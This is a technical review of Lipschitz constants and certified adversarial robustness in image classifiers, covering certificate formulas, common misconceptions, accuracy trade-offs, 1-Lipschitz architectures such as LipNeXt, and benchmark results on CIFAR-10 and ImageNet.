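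The true share $p$ is an average over infinitely many noisy copies, but a program can only estimate it from a finite sample. Brau and colleagues therefore describe the resulting guarantee as probabilistic, and more confidence requires more computation. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, we can conclude, with a 0.1% chance of error, that the true share is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of 1.23 for $\sigma=0.5$. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius rises to 1.91, but the computation is a hundred times greater. Unlike a sampled slope, this estimate has a known risk of being wrong. Among 10,000 images certified at that error rate, we should expect at most about ten false certificates.

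## Does a large Lipschitz constant mean that a network is easy to fool?

A large Lipschitz constant does not necessarily mean that a network is easy to fool. The certificate formula divides the margin by the constant, so for a given margin, a larger constant gives a smaller certified radius. But this radius is only a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which may be farther away. Many researchers still assume that a large constant makes a network easy to fool. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025), for example, repeats the common expectation that networks with smaller constants are more robust against attacks.

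The smallest perturbation that fools a network may be much longer than the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant, so a large constant does not necessarily make the network easy to fool. It would if the ratio were an upper limit on the length of that perturbation, which is an easy mistake to make. In their review, Luo and colleagues describe the ratio as an upper bound on the adversarial perturbation.

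What does follow from the formula is an inference in the opposite direction. If a perturbation of length $d$ changes a prediction that had margin $M$, then

$$L\ge\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,d}.$$

A network with a large Lipschitz constant may still be hard to fool, although any network that is easy to fool on inputs with wide margins must have a large constant.

### The constant depends on the scale of the scores

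Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that any ordinary network $g$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ can be turned into a 1-Lipschitz network, $g/L$, by dividing its scores by $L$. Dividing all scores by the same positive number does not change which score is highest, so the two networks make the same decisions and have the same accuracy and adversarial examples.

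Suppose a network with $L=10$ scores a picture 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". The margin is 2, and the certified radius is $2/(10\sqrt2)\approx0.141$. Dividing the network's outputs by 10 changes the scores to 0.3 and 0.1, the margin to 0.2 and the constant to 1, but the radius is still $0.2/\sqrt2\approx0.141$. Comparing two networks' constants therefore means little without also considering their margins. Béthune and colleagues make this argument, but a few sentences earlier they write that networks with a high constant "become vulnerable to adversarial attacks".

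The same problem affects local constants. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a classifier can have a very large margin and almost no loss at a point while its local constant around that point is huge. The paper concludes that a prediction can look reliable and still be unstable. That conclusion is true, but a large local constant is not enough to show it. At $x=1$, a classifier that decides by the sign of $1000x$ has a large margin, almost no loss and a local constant of 1,000, but no perturbation smaller than 1 changes its decision.

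A small constant is not evidence of robustness either. If a 1-Lipschitz network scores a picture 0.201 for "cat" and 0.200 for "dog", the certified radius is 0.0007. The certificate is correct, but it doesn't cover even a change of one brightness level in a single pixel, which is about 0.004. Brau and colleagues warn that a 1-Lipschitz network tends to produce certificates with such small radii if it was not trained for large margins.

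### A robust classifier can have a huge constant

The ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant doesn't measure robustness, even though rescaling leaves it unchanged. The constant is the network's steepest slope anywhere, which may occur far from the data.

Suppose all the data lie at $-1$ and $+1$, and a classifier decides by the sign of $\tanh(1000x)$. The decision changes only at 0, so each data point keeps its prediction under any perturbation shorter than 1. No classifier that separates them can do better for both points at once. But the function's Lipschitz constant is 1,000, its slope at zero, and its value at the data points is practically 1 or $-1$. When the sign of a single score decides the class, the certified radius is the absolute value of the score divided by the Lipschitz constant. Here that is about 0.001, a thousand times smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary.

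Liang and Huang (2021), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, examined the whole chain of reasoning behind the common belief. According to this reasoning, large layer norms cause a large global constant, which causes large local constants around the data, which make the output change sharply enough to alter predictions.

The first step fails because layers can cancel each other out. Liang and Huang prove that a ReLU network can have a Lipschitz constant of 0 even when all its layers have arbitrarily large norms. For example, $\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(x)$ stays 0 however much one scales up the weights.

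Liang and Huang show that the second step fails as well. They assume that points from different classes are always more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest perturbation an attacker may use. Under this assumption, they prove that some neural network classifies every point correctly under every allowed perturbation, and that such a network can have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant. The result holds for nearly all common activation functions.

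The second result would be trivial for classifiers that pick the highest score, because multiplying all the scores by a large number would raise the Lipschitz constant without changing the predictions. Liang and Huang's network instead outputs one number and predicts the nearest class label, with the labels numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so rescaling the output would change the predictions. The constant can still be large because the assumption leaves a gap between the neighbourhoods of different classes. No allowed perturbation of a data point lands in this gap, so the function can be arbitrarily steep there.

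The assumption is plausible for images. Liang and Huang argue that an attack size is reasonable only if people would still give every altered image its original label. Neighbourhoods of that size around images from different classes cannot overlap, since an image in the overlap would need two labels. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) likewise observes that many real tasks have well-separated classes. According to Liang and Huang, that paper found that the images in CIFAR-10 are separated by much more than the usual attack sizes require. The theorem proves only that a suitable network exists, without giving a way to train one. Separation between the images in a dataset also doesn't guarantee separation between all the images a network might receive.

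### What happened to robustness when layer norms changed

Liang and Huang also tested the belief experimentally. They trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods that keep layer norms small. Weight decay penalises large weights, singular value clipping caps each layer's singular values at a chosen maximum, and their own method, norm decay, penalises the l1 or l-infinity norm of each layer. They ran AutoAttack with l-infinity perturbations of 1/255, because nearly all predictions failed at 4/255. This table gives the percentage of test images that each network still classified correctly, with each method at its strongest setting.

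| Network | No norm control | Weight decay | Singular value clipping | l1 norm decay | l-infinity norm decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2 | 56.3 | 48.8 | 56.5 | 56.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0 | 28.2 | 35.2 | 24.5 | 20.0 |
| SENet-18 | 35.7 | 23.5 | 30.5 | 33.6 | 28.6 |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8 | 23.7 | 27.7 | 29.2 | 23.2 |

Strong norm control lowered robust accuracy in all sixteen cases, by up to 17 percentage points. Accuracy without attacks often rose at the same time. With the strongest weight decay, for example, the ResNet's went from 93.2% to 94.3%. Milder settings gave mixed results. Some helped, such as clipping the ResNet's singular values at 1.5, which raised its robust accuracy from 37.0% to 43.2%. The experiment is good evidence that smaller norms don't reliably make a network more robust, but it doesn't show that norm control is always harmful.

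In a second experiment, Liang and Huang trained the same four architectures with three kinds of adversarial training. These networks were much more robust than the ordinary ones, but their layer norms were about as large or larger, especially in the robust ResNet and SENet. Ranking the networks by layer norm would therefore have wrongly identified the ordinary ones as more robust.

Both experiments measured the norms of individual layers, not the Lipschitz constants of the whole networks. Networks such as ResNet normally contain batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs to a standard size. If the weights just before this step are halved, the rescaling compensates and the network computes almost the same function. The norms of those weights can therefore change a great deal while the network's Lipschitz constant barely changes.

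Liang and Huang suspect that controlling the norms leaves a network less free to become flat around the data, but they did not test this explanation.

One of their other arguments is weaker because it relies on an attack that the network was not designed to resist. They attacked a network by Li and others, in which every layer has an l2 norm of at most 1, using l-infinity perturbations of 8/255. Only 8.4% of its predictions were still correct, compared with 59.5% for the best defences of the time. A network with an l2 bound is designed to resist perturbations that are short in l2, but changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an l2 length of 1.74. That is about twelve times 36/255, the radius at which researchers usually certify such networks.

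### Why ordinary training makes the constant grow

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With two classes, labels $y=\pm1$ and a single score $f(x)$, the loss on one example is

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-y f(x)}\big).$$

This is always above zero. It approaches zero only as the score goes to plus infinity for an example with label $+1$, or to minus infinity for one with label $-1$. Now take two training examples $x_1$ and $x_2$ with different labels. As the average loss approaches zero, their scores move infinitely far apart, but the distance between the examples themselves is fixed. Since

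$$L\ge\frac{|f(x_1)-f(x_2)|}{\|x_1-x_2\|},$$

the Lipschitz constant must go to infinity. Béthune and colleagues prove this for unconstrained networks in general, and they add that at least one weight matrix must grow without limit.

A simple example is the classifier $f(x)=wx$ with $w>0$, applied to inputs at $-1$ and $+1$ that are labelled by their signs. Its Lipschitz constant is $w$. It classifies both points correctly for every $w$, but the loss falls from 0.31 at $w=1$ to 0.0067 at $w=5$ and 0.000045 at $w=10$. Training can always reduce the loss by increasing $w$, so the loss has no minimum. Increasing the Lipschitz constant doesn't affect robustness here, because the decision boundary stays at zero and each point can still move by any distance less than 1 without changing label.

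In practice the growth slows down because the gradient is almost zero once the scores are large. Techniques such as weight decay also limit the growth. Béthune and colleagues think that the small gradients and rounding in computer arithmetic have kept the problem from attracting much attention. They still observed it in a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, where the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%. This growth alone does not show that the network became more fragile, because the margins may have grown as well.

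Limiting the Lipschitz constant during training, unlike dividing the scores afterwards, keeps a network from reducing its loss just by making its scores larger. The network can then widen its margins only by changing the shape of the function, for example by moving the decision boundary away from the training examples.

Chiron and colleagues show the difference using temperature scaling, a standard way to correct a network's confidence by rescaling all its scores by one number, which leaves every certified radius unchanged. For a 1-Lipschitz network, the best correction was to multiply the scores by about 1.85. When they trained networks under different limits on the Lipschitz constant, the one with the most accurate confidence had a limit of about 32. If the limit only set the scale of the scores, these two numbers should have been about the same. The network with the limit of 32 was also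 much more accurate than the 1-Lipschitz one, so the two had learned different functions.

Their CIFAR-10 results also show that a smaller limit made correct answers harder to overturn. With a limit of 1, about 75% of the network's correct answers survived AutoAttack at an l2 radius of 0.5, compared with 66% for a limit of 4, 54% for 16 and 37% for 128. But a smaller limit left fewer correct answers to begin with, so the limit of 4 gave the highest robust accuracy. Robust accuracy was almost equal for the limits of 1 and 16, at 47% and 46%. All these networks had the same basic design and training method, which makes their constants easier to compare than those of unrelated networks.

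### What a known constant adds

A large margin doesn't guarantee robustness when the network's Lipschitz constant is unknown. For example, an October 2026 comparison by Brau and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-56 and a 1-Lipschitz network on one photograph. They plotted how each network's margin changed as they altered the photograph in the direction that reduced the margin fastest, and in a random direction perpendicular to it.

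The plot shows that the ResNet loses its margin of 10.2 within a distance of about 0.07, so its decision boundary is at most about that far from the photograph. The 1-Lipschitz network's certified radius guarantees that its boundary is at least about 0.24 away, and implies a margin of only about 0.34. The 1-Lipschitz network is therefore certainly more robust at this photograph, by a factor of at least three, although its margin is thirty times smaller.

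The ResNet's margin was large mostly because its scores were on a larger scale. A drop of 10.2 within a distance of 0.07 implies a Lipschitz constant of at least 103. If we divide the ResNet's scores by its constant to put the two networks on the same scale, its margin is at most 0.1, compared with 0.34 for the 1-Lipschitz network. We can't tell from a single photograph how large the difference usually is.

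The main argument for controlling the constant is that, when it is known and small, the margin can be used to prove robustness. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) apply this idea to training in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. Their method adds a class meaning "not certified", whose score is the highest that any rival class could reach, relative to the winner, within the chosen radius according to the Lipschitz bound. This class is never the right answer, so the network has to make the correct class win by a large enough margin to be certified.

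They compared this method with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 at an l2 radius of 36/255. The attack was PGD, which repeatedly follows the gradient towards a wrong answer.

| Training | Correct, no attack | Correct after PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.7% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Leino and colleagues | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |

The training method more than doubled accuracy under attack, and the certificate verified most of that robustness. For the ordinary network, the certificate verified no predictions, although the network still classified 31.9% of the test images correctly under attack.

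A robustness guarantee based on a Lipschitz constant requires proof of that constant. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) studies classifiers that convert an image into a vector, called an embedding, and then classify the embedding. If the conversion has Lipschitz constant $L$ and the second step tolerates changes of up to $\varepsilon$ in the embedding, the whole classifier tolerates changes of up to $\varepsilon/L$ in the image. The training method penalises the network whenever a training image and a randomly chosen neighbour violate the desired $L$. According to the paper, this penalty does not guarantee any particular constant. Without that guarantee, robustness to changes in the embedding does not establish robustness to changes in the image, because a tiny change to the image could still move the embedding a long way.

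### Over what region must a local constant hold?

A local constant can repair the certificate for classifiers like $\tanh(1000x)$, which are steep only far from the data. To certify a radius $\varepsilon$ at an input $x$, as Leino and colleagues explain, it is enough to limit how fast the scores change between any two points in the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$. If $L(x,\varepsilon)$ is the local constant for that ball, the prediction is safe whenever

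$$M>\sqrt2\,L(x,\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon .$$

The local Lipschitz constant depends on the radius $\varepsilon$ being certified, since a larger ball may include steeper parts of the function. For $\tanh(1000x)$ at $x=1$, the ball of radius 0.99 extends down to 0.01, where the function is steepest, with a slope of about 0.000008. The score of 1 is far more than enough to certify this radius. The largest radius we can certify this way is about 0.996, almost the true distance of 1, whereas the global constant gave 0.001.

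A Lipschitz constant computed over too small a region can give an absurdly large radius. Within 0.5 of $x=1$, the slope of $\tanh(1000x)$ is so close to zero that dividing the score by it gives an astronomically large radius. But that bound on the slope holds only within 0.5 of the input, so it proves robustness only up to a radius of 0.5. The slope at the input alone doesn't prove robustness at any radius, even if that slope is tiny.

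The ball must also use the same norm as the attack. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), for example, considers l-infinity attacks and so defines its local constant over an l-infinity ball. The paper notes that exact local constants are also intractable to compute, so in practice certificates rely on upper bounds.

A small enough local Lipschitz constant guarantees a stable prediction, but a large one does not imply an unstable prediction. This limits Liang and Huang's conclusion that local constants are "what really matters" for robustness. Under their nearest-label rule, suppose that the output around an input of class 1 is $1+0.4\sin(1000x)$. The output changes steeply enough to give a local constant of 400, but it stays between 0.6 and 1.4, so the nearest label is always 1.

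Local bounds may still be a useful indicator in practice. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computed proved local bounds for two networks, one with ordinary training and one trained to be robust, and found that they broadly followed how often attacks succeeded. The bounds and attacks used balls of the same size, with radii down to 1/256. Two networks are too few to show that this holds generally.

Local bounds also take more computation, because each input needs a new bound, while a global bound is computed once after training. Leino and colleagues prove that the global constant is enough in principle. If local constants certify a classifier's predictions on a finite set of points, there is another classifier that makes the same predictions on those points and whose global constant certifies them at the same radius. The new classifier's score grows at a steady rate with distance from the decision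 boundary. For the data at $-1$ and $+1$, we can replace $\tanh(1000x)$ with $x$, which gives the same decisions with a constant of 1 and a global certificate of exactly 1.

Training may not find such a function, and the computed bound may be higher than the true constant. The steepest slopes Leino and colleagues found in their own networks were 83% of the proved global bound on MNIST, about 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Around the test images, the average local constant they found was only 6% to 35% of the global bound, so these networks were much flatter near the data than the bound used in their certificates allowed. For ordinary networks, the share was close to zero.

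## Must a network with a limited Lipschitz constant be less accurate?

Béthune and colleagues prove that limiting a classification network's Lipschitz constant does not restrict where it can place its decision boundaries, only how steeply its scores can change. Networks with a limited constant usually classify fewer test images correctly than ordinary networks do, so their lower accuracy must have another cause. Many researchers nevertheless blame the limit itself. Huster, Chiang and Chadha wrote in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) that Lipschitz-based methods have "some representational limitations" that may keep them from working on harder problems. Béthune and colleagues quote this passage as an example of a misconception.

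### A 1-Lipschitz function can draw any boundary

Dividing an ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz network with the same decisions, but its margins may be too small to be useful. A better construction uses the *signed distance* to the decision boundary. Suppose that two classes occupy regions $A$ and $B$ that do not touch and are closed, meaning that they include their own edges. The decision boundary is the set of points equally far from $A$ and $B$. Let $f(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to this boundary, positive on $A$'s side and negative on $B$'s. The sign of $f(x)$ gives the right class everywhere in $A$ and $B$.

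The signed distance $f$ is 1-Lipschitz however jagged the boundary is. If two points lie on the same side, their distances to the boundary differ by at most the distance between the points. If they lie on opposite sides, their values of $f$ differ by the sum of their distances to the boundary. The straight line between them crosses the boundary, so it is at least as long as that sum. To illustrate this, Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, whose outline is almost a fractal, and the network handled the sharp corners.

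Signed distances also give the best possible certificates. If a 1-Lipschitz classifier decides by the sign of one score $f(x)$, its certified radius is $|f(x)|$, and when $f$ is a signed distance, this radius equals the true distance to the boundary. The function $x$, which replaced $\tanh(1000x)$ in the example with data at $-1$ and $+1$, is a signed distance. Nobody can write down the ideal signed distance for a real task, because that would require knowing the best boundary in advance.

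The limit does reduce accuracy in regression, where the output's value has to be right and not just its sign. Suppose the target is $5x$ for inputs between $-1$ and $1$. The target rises by 10 over this interval, but a 1-Lipschitz function can rise by at most 2, so it is wrong by at least 4 at one of the two ends.

Béthune and colleagues also trained a 1-Lipschitz classifier on images from the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset with random labels, so there was no pattern to learn. They trained it until it reproduced 99.96% of the labels. The network can therefore draw an extremely complicated boundary. But this is accuracy on the training images, and it doesn't establish that the network has useful certified radii or performs well on new images.

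### The loss temperature sets the trade-off

If the limit permits every boundary, why do 1-Lipschitz networks often make more mistakes? Béthune and colleagues attribute part of the answer to a setting in the loss that most programmers leave at its default. With labels $y=\pm1$, the cross-entropy loss on one example is

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-\tau\,y f(x)}\big),$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature, normally 1. An ordinary network can make its scores as large as it likes, so $\tau$ hardly matters. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot, and $\tau$ then determines whether training favours a few more correct answers or wider margins on the answers that are already correct.

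In a dataset of 20 points on a line, nine negative examples lie at 0, one positive at 1, one negative at 2 and nine positives at 3. The linear function $f(x)=x-1.5$ classifies 18 points correctly, each with a certified radius of 1.5, but gets the two in the middle wrong. A zigzag function with values $-0.5$, $0.5$, $-0.5$ and $0.5$ at the four positions classifies all 20 correctly, but with a certified radius of only 0.5. Both functions are 1-Lipschitz. The linear function has the lower average loss at $\tau=1$ (0.28 against 0.47), while the zigzag has the lower average loss at $\tau=10$ (0.007 against 0.50).

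The trade-off in this example would exist without any Lipschitz limit. Neighbouring points with different labels are only 1 apart, so no classifier can get all 20 right and keep each answer stable beyond a distance of 0.5. The temperature only selects a point on the trade-off. Béthune and colleagues saw the same effect in a trained network when each class consisted of a large cluster and a small one. The network treated the small clusters as noise at low temperatures and fitted them at high temperatures. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the best function is the one with the largest average certified radius, where the radius counts as negative for wrong answers. Béthune and colleagues prove that such a classifier can be barely better than guessing even if the classes do not overlap.

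A small 1-Lipschitz network with a well-chosen temperature or margin setting reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. It had no residual connections, batch normalisation or dropout, which ordinary networks commonly use to raise accuracy.

Raising the temperature has the same effect on the loss as raising the Lipschitz limit, because both multiply the scores. (Some papers divide by the temperature instead, which reverses the meaning of "high" and "low".) The CIFAR-10 results of Chiron and colleagues for limits from 1 to 128 therefore show the same trade-off as varying the temperature would. Subtracting a fixed offset from the correct class's score during training pushes the network to score that class above the others by a larger margin. With a limit that their method adjusted automatically, an offset of 3 lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 76.9% and raised certified accuracy from 34.5%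 to 63.1%.

When a network's Lipschitz constant is limited to 1, a temperature in the loss changes which of the functions the network can represent has the lowest loss, but it doesn't add to those functions. Chiron and colleagues describe the effect differently, writing that the limit hinders the network's expressivity and that a temperature helps to overcome this.

### Limits that come from the building blocks

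The usual way of building 1-Lipschitz networks is to limit each layer's Lipschitz constant separately, and this does restrict what the networks can represent. For example, a plain chain of layers with ReLU activations and weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1 cannot represent even the absolute value $|x|$.

ReLU shortens the difference between two vectors whenever it clips a coordinate in which they differ. But $|x|$ changes by the full distance of 1 between $-1$ and 0, and again between 0 and 1, so no layer can shorten differences on either interval. ReLU therefore cannot clip any coordinate that varies with $x$ between $-1$ and 1. The network's graph is then a straight line on that interval, so the network cannot represent $|x|$.

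The obvious way to write $|x|$, as $\mathrm{relu}(x)+\mathrm{relu}(-x)$, uses two layers of norm $\sqrt2$. Scaling both down to norm 1 gives $|x|/2$. A classifier that outputs "yes" when $|x|>1$ still makes the same decisions, since $(|x|-1)/2$ has the same sign as $|x|-1$. But at $x=3$ the score falls from 2 to 1, so with a Lipschitz bound of 1 the certified radius is 1, although the boundary is 2 away. Scaling down the layers and their biases in this way preserves the decisions of any ReLU network. Limiting the layer norms therefore reduces the certified radius, but it lowers accuracy only if training recovers the radius by misclassifying more inputs.

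Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) introduced an activation called GroupSort to avoid the loss. Brau and colleagues explain that it divides the numbers in a layer into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so unlike ReLU, it does not shrink gradients. The most common version, MaxMin, sorts pairs. With MaxMin, two layers whose weight matrices both have norm 1 can compute $|x|$. The first layer turns $x$ into the pair $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$, MaxMin turns this into $(|x|,-|x|)/\sqrt2$, and the final layer, with weights $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, returns $|x|$.

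Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. However, their proof limits the layers in the l-infinity norm, while most networks built for l2 certificates limit every layer in l2. The difference matters. Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, studied a function shaped like the letter N. It rises with slope 1, falls with slope $-1$ between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, and then rises again:

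$$\mathcal N(x)=\begin{cases}x+1 & x\le-\tfrac12\\ -x & -\tfrac12\le x\le\tfrac12\\ x-1 & x\ge\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

They prove that no network with l2-limited layers and MaxMin, ReLU or any other activation made of two straight pieces can represent this function exactly. From a training experiment on the interval from $-3$ to 3, they also concluded that MaxMin networks could not approximate it well. If the activation is N-shaped, with adjustable corners, a network of width 2 can represent every 1-Lipschitz function of one variable made of finitely many straight pieces. They have no such proof for functions of many variables, such as image classifiers.

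Residual connections offer another way out, even with ReLU. One such layer computes

$$x-\frac{2}{\|\theta\|_2^2}\,\theta^\top\mathrm{relu}(\theta x+b).$$

The layer's Jacobian is the identity minus a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2, so its own eigenvalues lie between $-1$ and 1 and the layer is 1-Lipschitz. With $\theta=-1$ and $b=0$, the layer becomes $x+2\,\mathrm{relu}(-x)$, which equals $|x|$. Brau and colleagues report a more general proof by Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set of inputs.

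These approximation theorems all concern functions with one output, but a classifier usually has one score per class. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody knows whether the same holds for vector outputs in general. This gap need not limit certificates, because one can use a separate single-output network for each class. Each network approximates the signed distance to the boundary of its class's region, positive inside and negative outside. At an input whose distance to the boundary is $d$, the right class scores $d$ and the nearest other class scores $-d$, so the margin is $2d$. A disturbance changes each score by at most its length, so it reduces the margin by at most twice its length. The certified radius is therefore $2d/2=d$, the true distance to the boundary. However, ten classes would require ten networks, which would take more computation than the single network with ten outputs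 that designers normally use.

### Why standard designs fail in l-infinity

The restrictions are much more severe when an attacker may change every pixel a little. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that the standard design for this case fails on some of the simplest classification tasks. In that design, the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to at most 1, and the activation function is applied to each neuron's output separately.

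The logical OR of $d$ inputs, each 0 or 1, is "no" if all inputs are 0 and "yes" otherwise. Any two different inputs are 1 apart in l-infinity, so a certified radius of 1/2 should be possible everywhere. Switching on only input $i$, starting from all zeros, changes a first-layer neuron by at most the absolute weight it gives that input. These weights add up to at most 1, so if we do this for each input separately, the sizes of the neuron's $d$ changes also add up to at most 1. The next layer takes weighted sums of such neurons, again with total absolute weight at most 1, so the same limit holds there and in every later layer.

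The $d$ changes add up to at most 1 for each of the two class scores, and so to at most 2 for the difference between the scores. At least one of the switches must therefore change the difference by no more than $2/d$. That switch has to turn a "no" into a "yes", so the answer before or after it has a margin of $1/d$ or less. In l-infinity, the certified radius of a 1-Lipschitz network is half the margin, so for that answer it is at most $1/(2d)$. With 784 inputs, as in an MNIST image, that is about a sixth of one brightness level.

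Zhang and colleagues prove the same limit for every task that depends only on how many inputs are 1, except those whose answer is always the same. They also prove that standard networks of any size approximate the largest of $d$ numbers hardly better than a constant. The maximum is itself 1-Lipschitz in l-infinity, and $\max_i x_i-\tfrac12$ solves the OR task with the full radius of 1/2. Designs that succeed in l-infinity therefore include operations such as maxima and sorting. MaxMin sorts only pairs, and for some tasks it needs a number of layers proportional to the number of inputs. Networks in which each neuron computes the l-infinity distance between its input and a stored vector need only two layers.

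### How layers are kept 1-Lipschitz

For the l2 norm, designers usually aim for orthogonal weight matrices, which leave the length of every vector unchanged. The product of the layers' norms is then a much tighter bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and gradients do not fade during backpropagation. Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to enforce orthogonality.

One can add a penalty to the loss, such as the squared size of $W^\top W-I$, which is zero only if $W$ is orthogonal. The penalty pushes $W$ towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it.

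Training can also adjust an unconstrained matrix $\theta$ and compute the weights from it with a formula that guarantees they satisfy the constraint. For example, the matrix exponential of $\theta-\theta^\top$ is orthogonal for every square $\theta$. Most of the literature takes this approach. The conversion slows training, but for most of these layers the program can store the final weights and use them without repeating it.

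The third approach starts with orthogonal weight matrices and updates them only in ways that keep them orthogonal. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used it to train 1-Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters. At each step, they multiply the weight matrix by a rotation. The steps are small, so the first few terms of a series approximate the rotation well, and computing them adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. The small approximation errors accumulate, so they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each pass through the data.

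This method works for square matrices but not directly for convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or $-1$. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore uses shifts instead. In each block, it moves a quarter of the channels by one pixel, in four different directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices before and after. Removing the shifts lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%. Training uses low-precision arithmetic, so the certificates also depend on how rounding errors are handled.

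### Current accuracy

Hu and colleagues compared LipNeXt with earlier networks, including LiResNet and BRONet. The table gives percentages of test images, and certified accuracy is for an l2 radius of 36/255. "Generated images" means that the training data included additional images from a diffusion model.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Correct | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
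| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet | 83 million | no | 81.0 | 69.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| ImageNet | LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 |
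| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the largest LipNeXt is about as accurate as the ordinary ResNet-18 that Chiron and colleagues trained, which got 93.0% right, and it certifies more than four fifths of the test images. This comparison favors LipNeXt, because the ResNet is far smaller and was trained without generated images. On ImageNet, the accuracy gap is still wide. ResNet-50, a standard 2015 network with about 25 million parameters, gets about 76% right, compared with 57% for a LipNeXt roughly eighty times its size.

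Size alone explains little of LipNeXt's lead on CIFAR-10, since its 64-million-parameter version already certifies slightly more images than its rivals do. On ImageNet, the lead is small after accounting for training data. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies only half a percentage point more images than an 86-million-parameter BRONet trained with generated images. The lead is larger at an l2 radius of 1, where LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of images and LiResNet certifies 14.2%.

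Researchers have also limited the Lipschitz constants of networks for semantic segmentation, which assign a class to every pixel. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) reports competitive pixel accuracy on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. Its networks compute certificates for images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in less than a tenth of a second.

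### What a radius of 36/255 covers

The usual radius of 36/255, about 0.141, is an l2 distance between images whose brightness values run from 0 to 1. It covers changing one value by 36 levels of 1/255 each, or changing 1,296 values by one level each, since $\sqrt{1296}=36$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the certificate does not cover changing all of them by one level.

In general, changing $n$ numbers by $r$ each has an l2 length of $r\sqrt n$. An l2 radius of $\varepsilon$ therefore guarantees an l-infinity radius of only $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$. For a CIFAR-10 image,

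$$\frac{36/255}{\sqrt{3072}}\approx\frac{0.65}{255},$$

or about two thirds of a brightness level. Attacks in l-infinity research often allow 8 levels. An ImageNet picture at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and there the same l2 radius guarantees less than a tenth of a level. Even an l2 radius of 1 guarantees only about 0.66 levels.

A certified l-infinity radius is also a valid l2 radius of the same size, because the l2 length of a change is never smaller than its largest coordinate. A certified accuracy of 82% at an l2 radius of 36/255 is a real guarantee, but against changes far smaller than those people can easily see.

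### Robustness needs more data

Even at this small radius, certified accuracy depends strongly on the amount of training data. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, using the same amount of computation for each. Each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy. Training longer on the same data helped much less.

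They give a theoretical example of why robustness can require so much data. Each input has many coordinates equal to $+1$ or $-1$ and one last coordinate that is tiny. The sign of the tiny coordinate always matches the label, so a classifier that reads it is perfectly accurate. But an attacker can erase it with a tiny change, so a robust classifier has to use the large coordinates. These also determine the label, but through an arbitrary table with a label for every combination. A learner can only memorise the combinations it has seen and guess the rest. With 50,000 training examples and 23 coordinates, it has seen at most about 1% of the table. Its robust accuracy is then below 51% on average over all possible tables, although a perfectly robust classifier exists.

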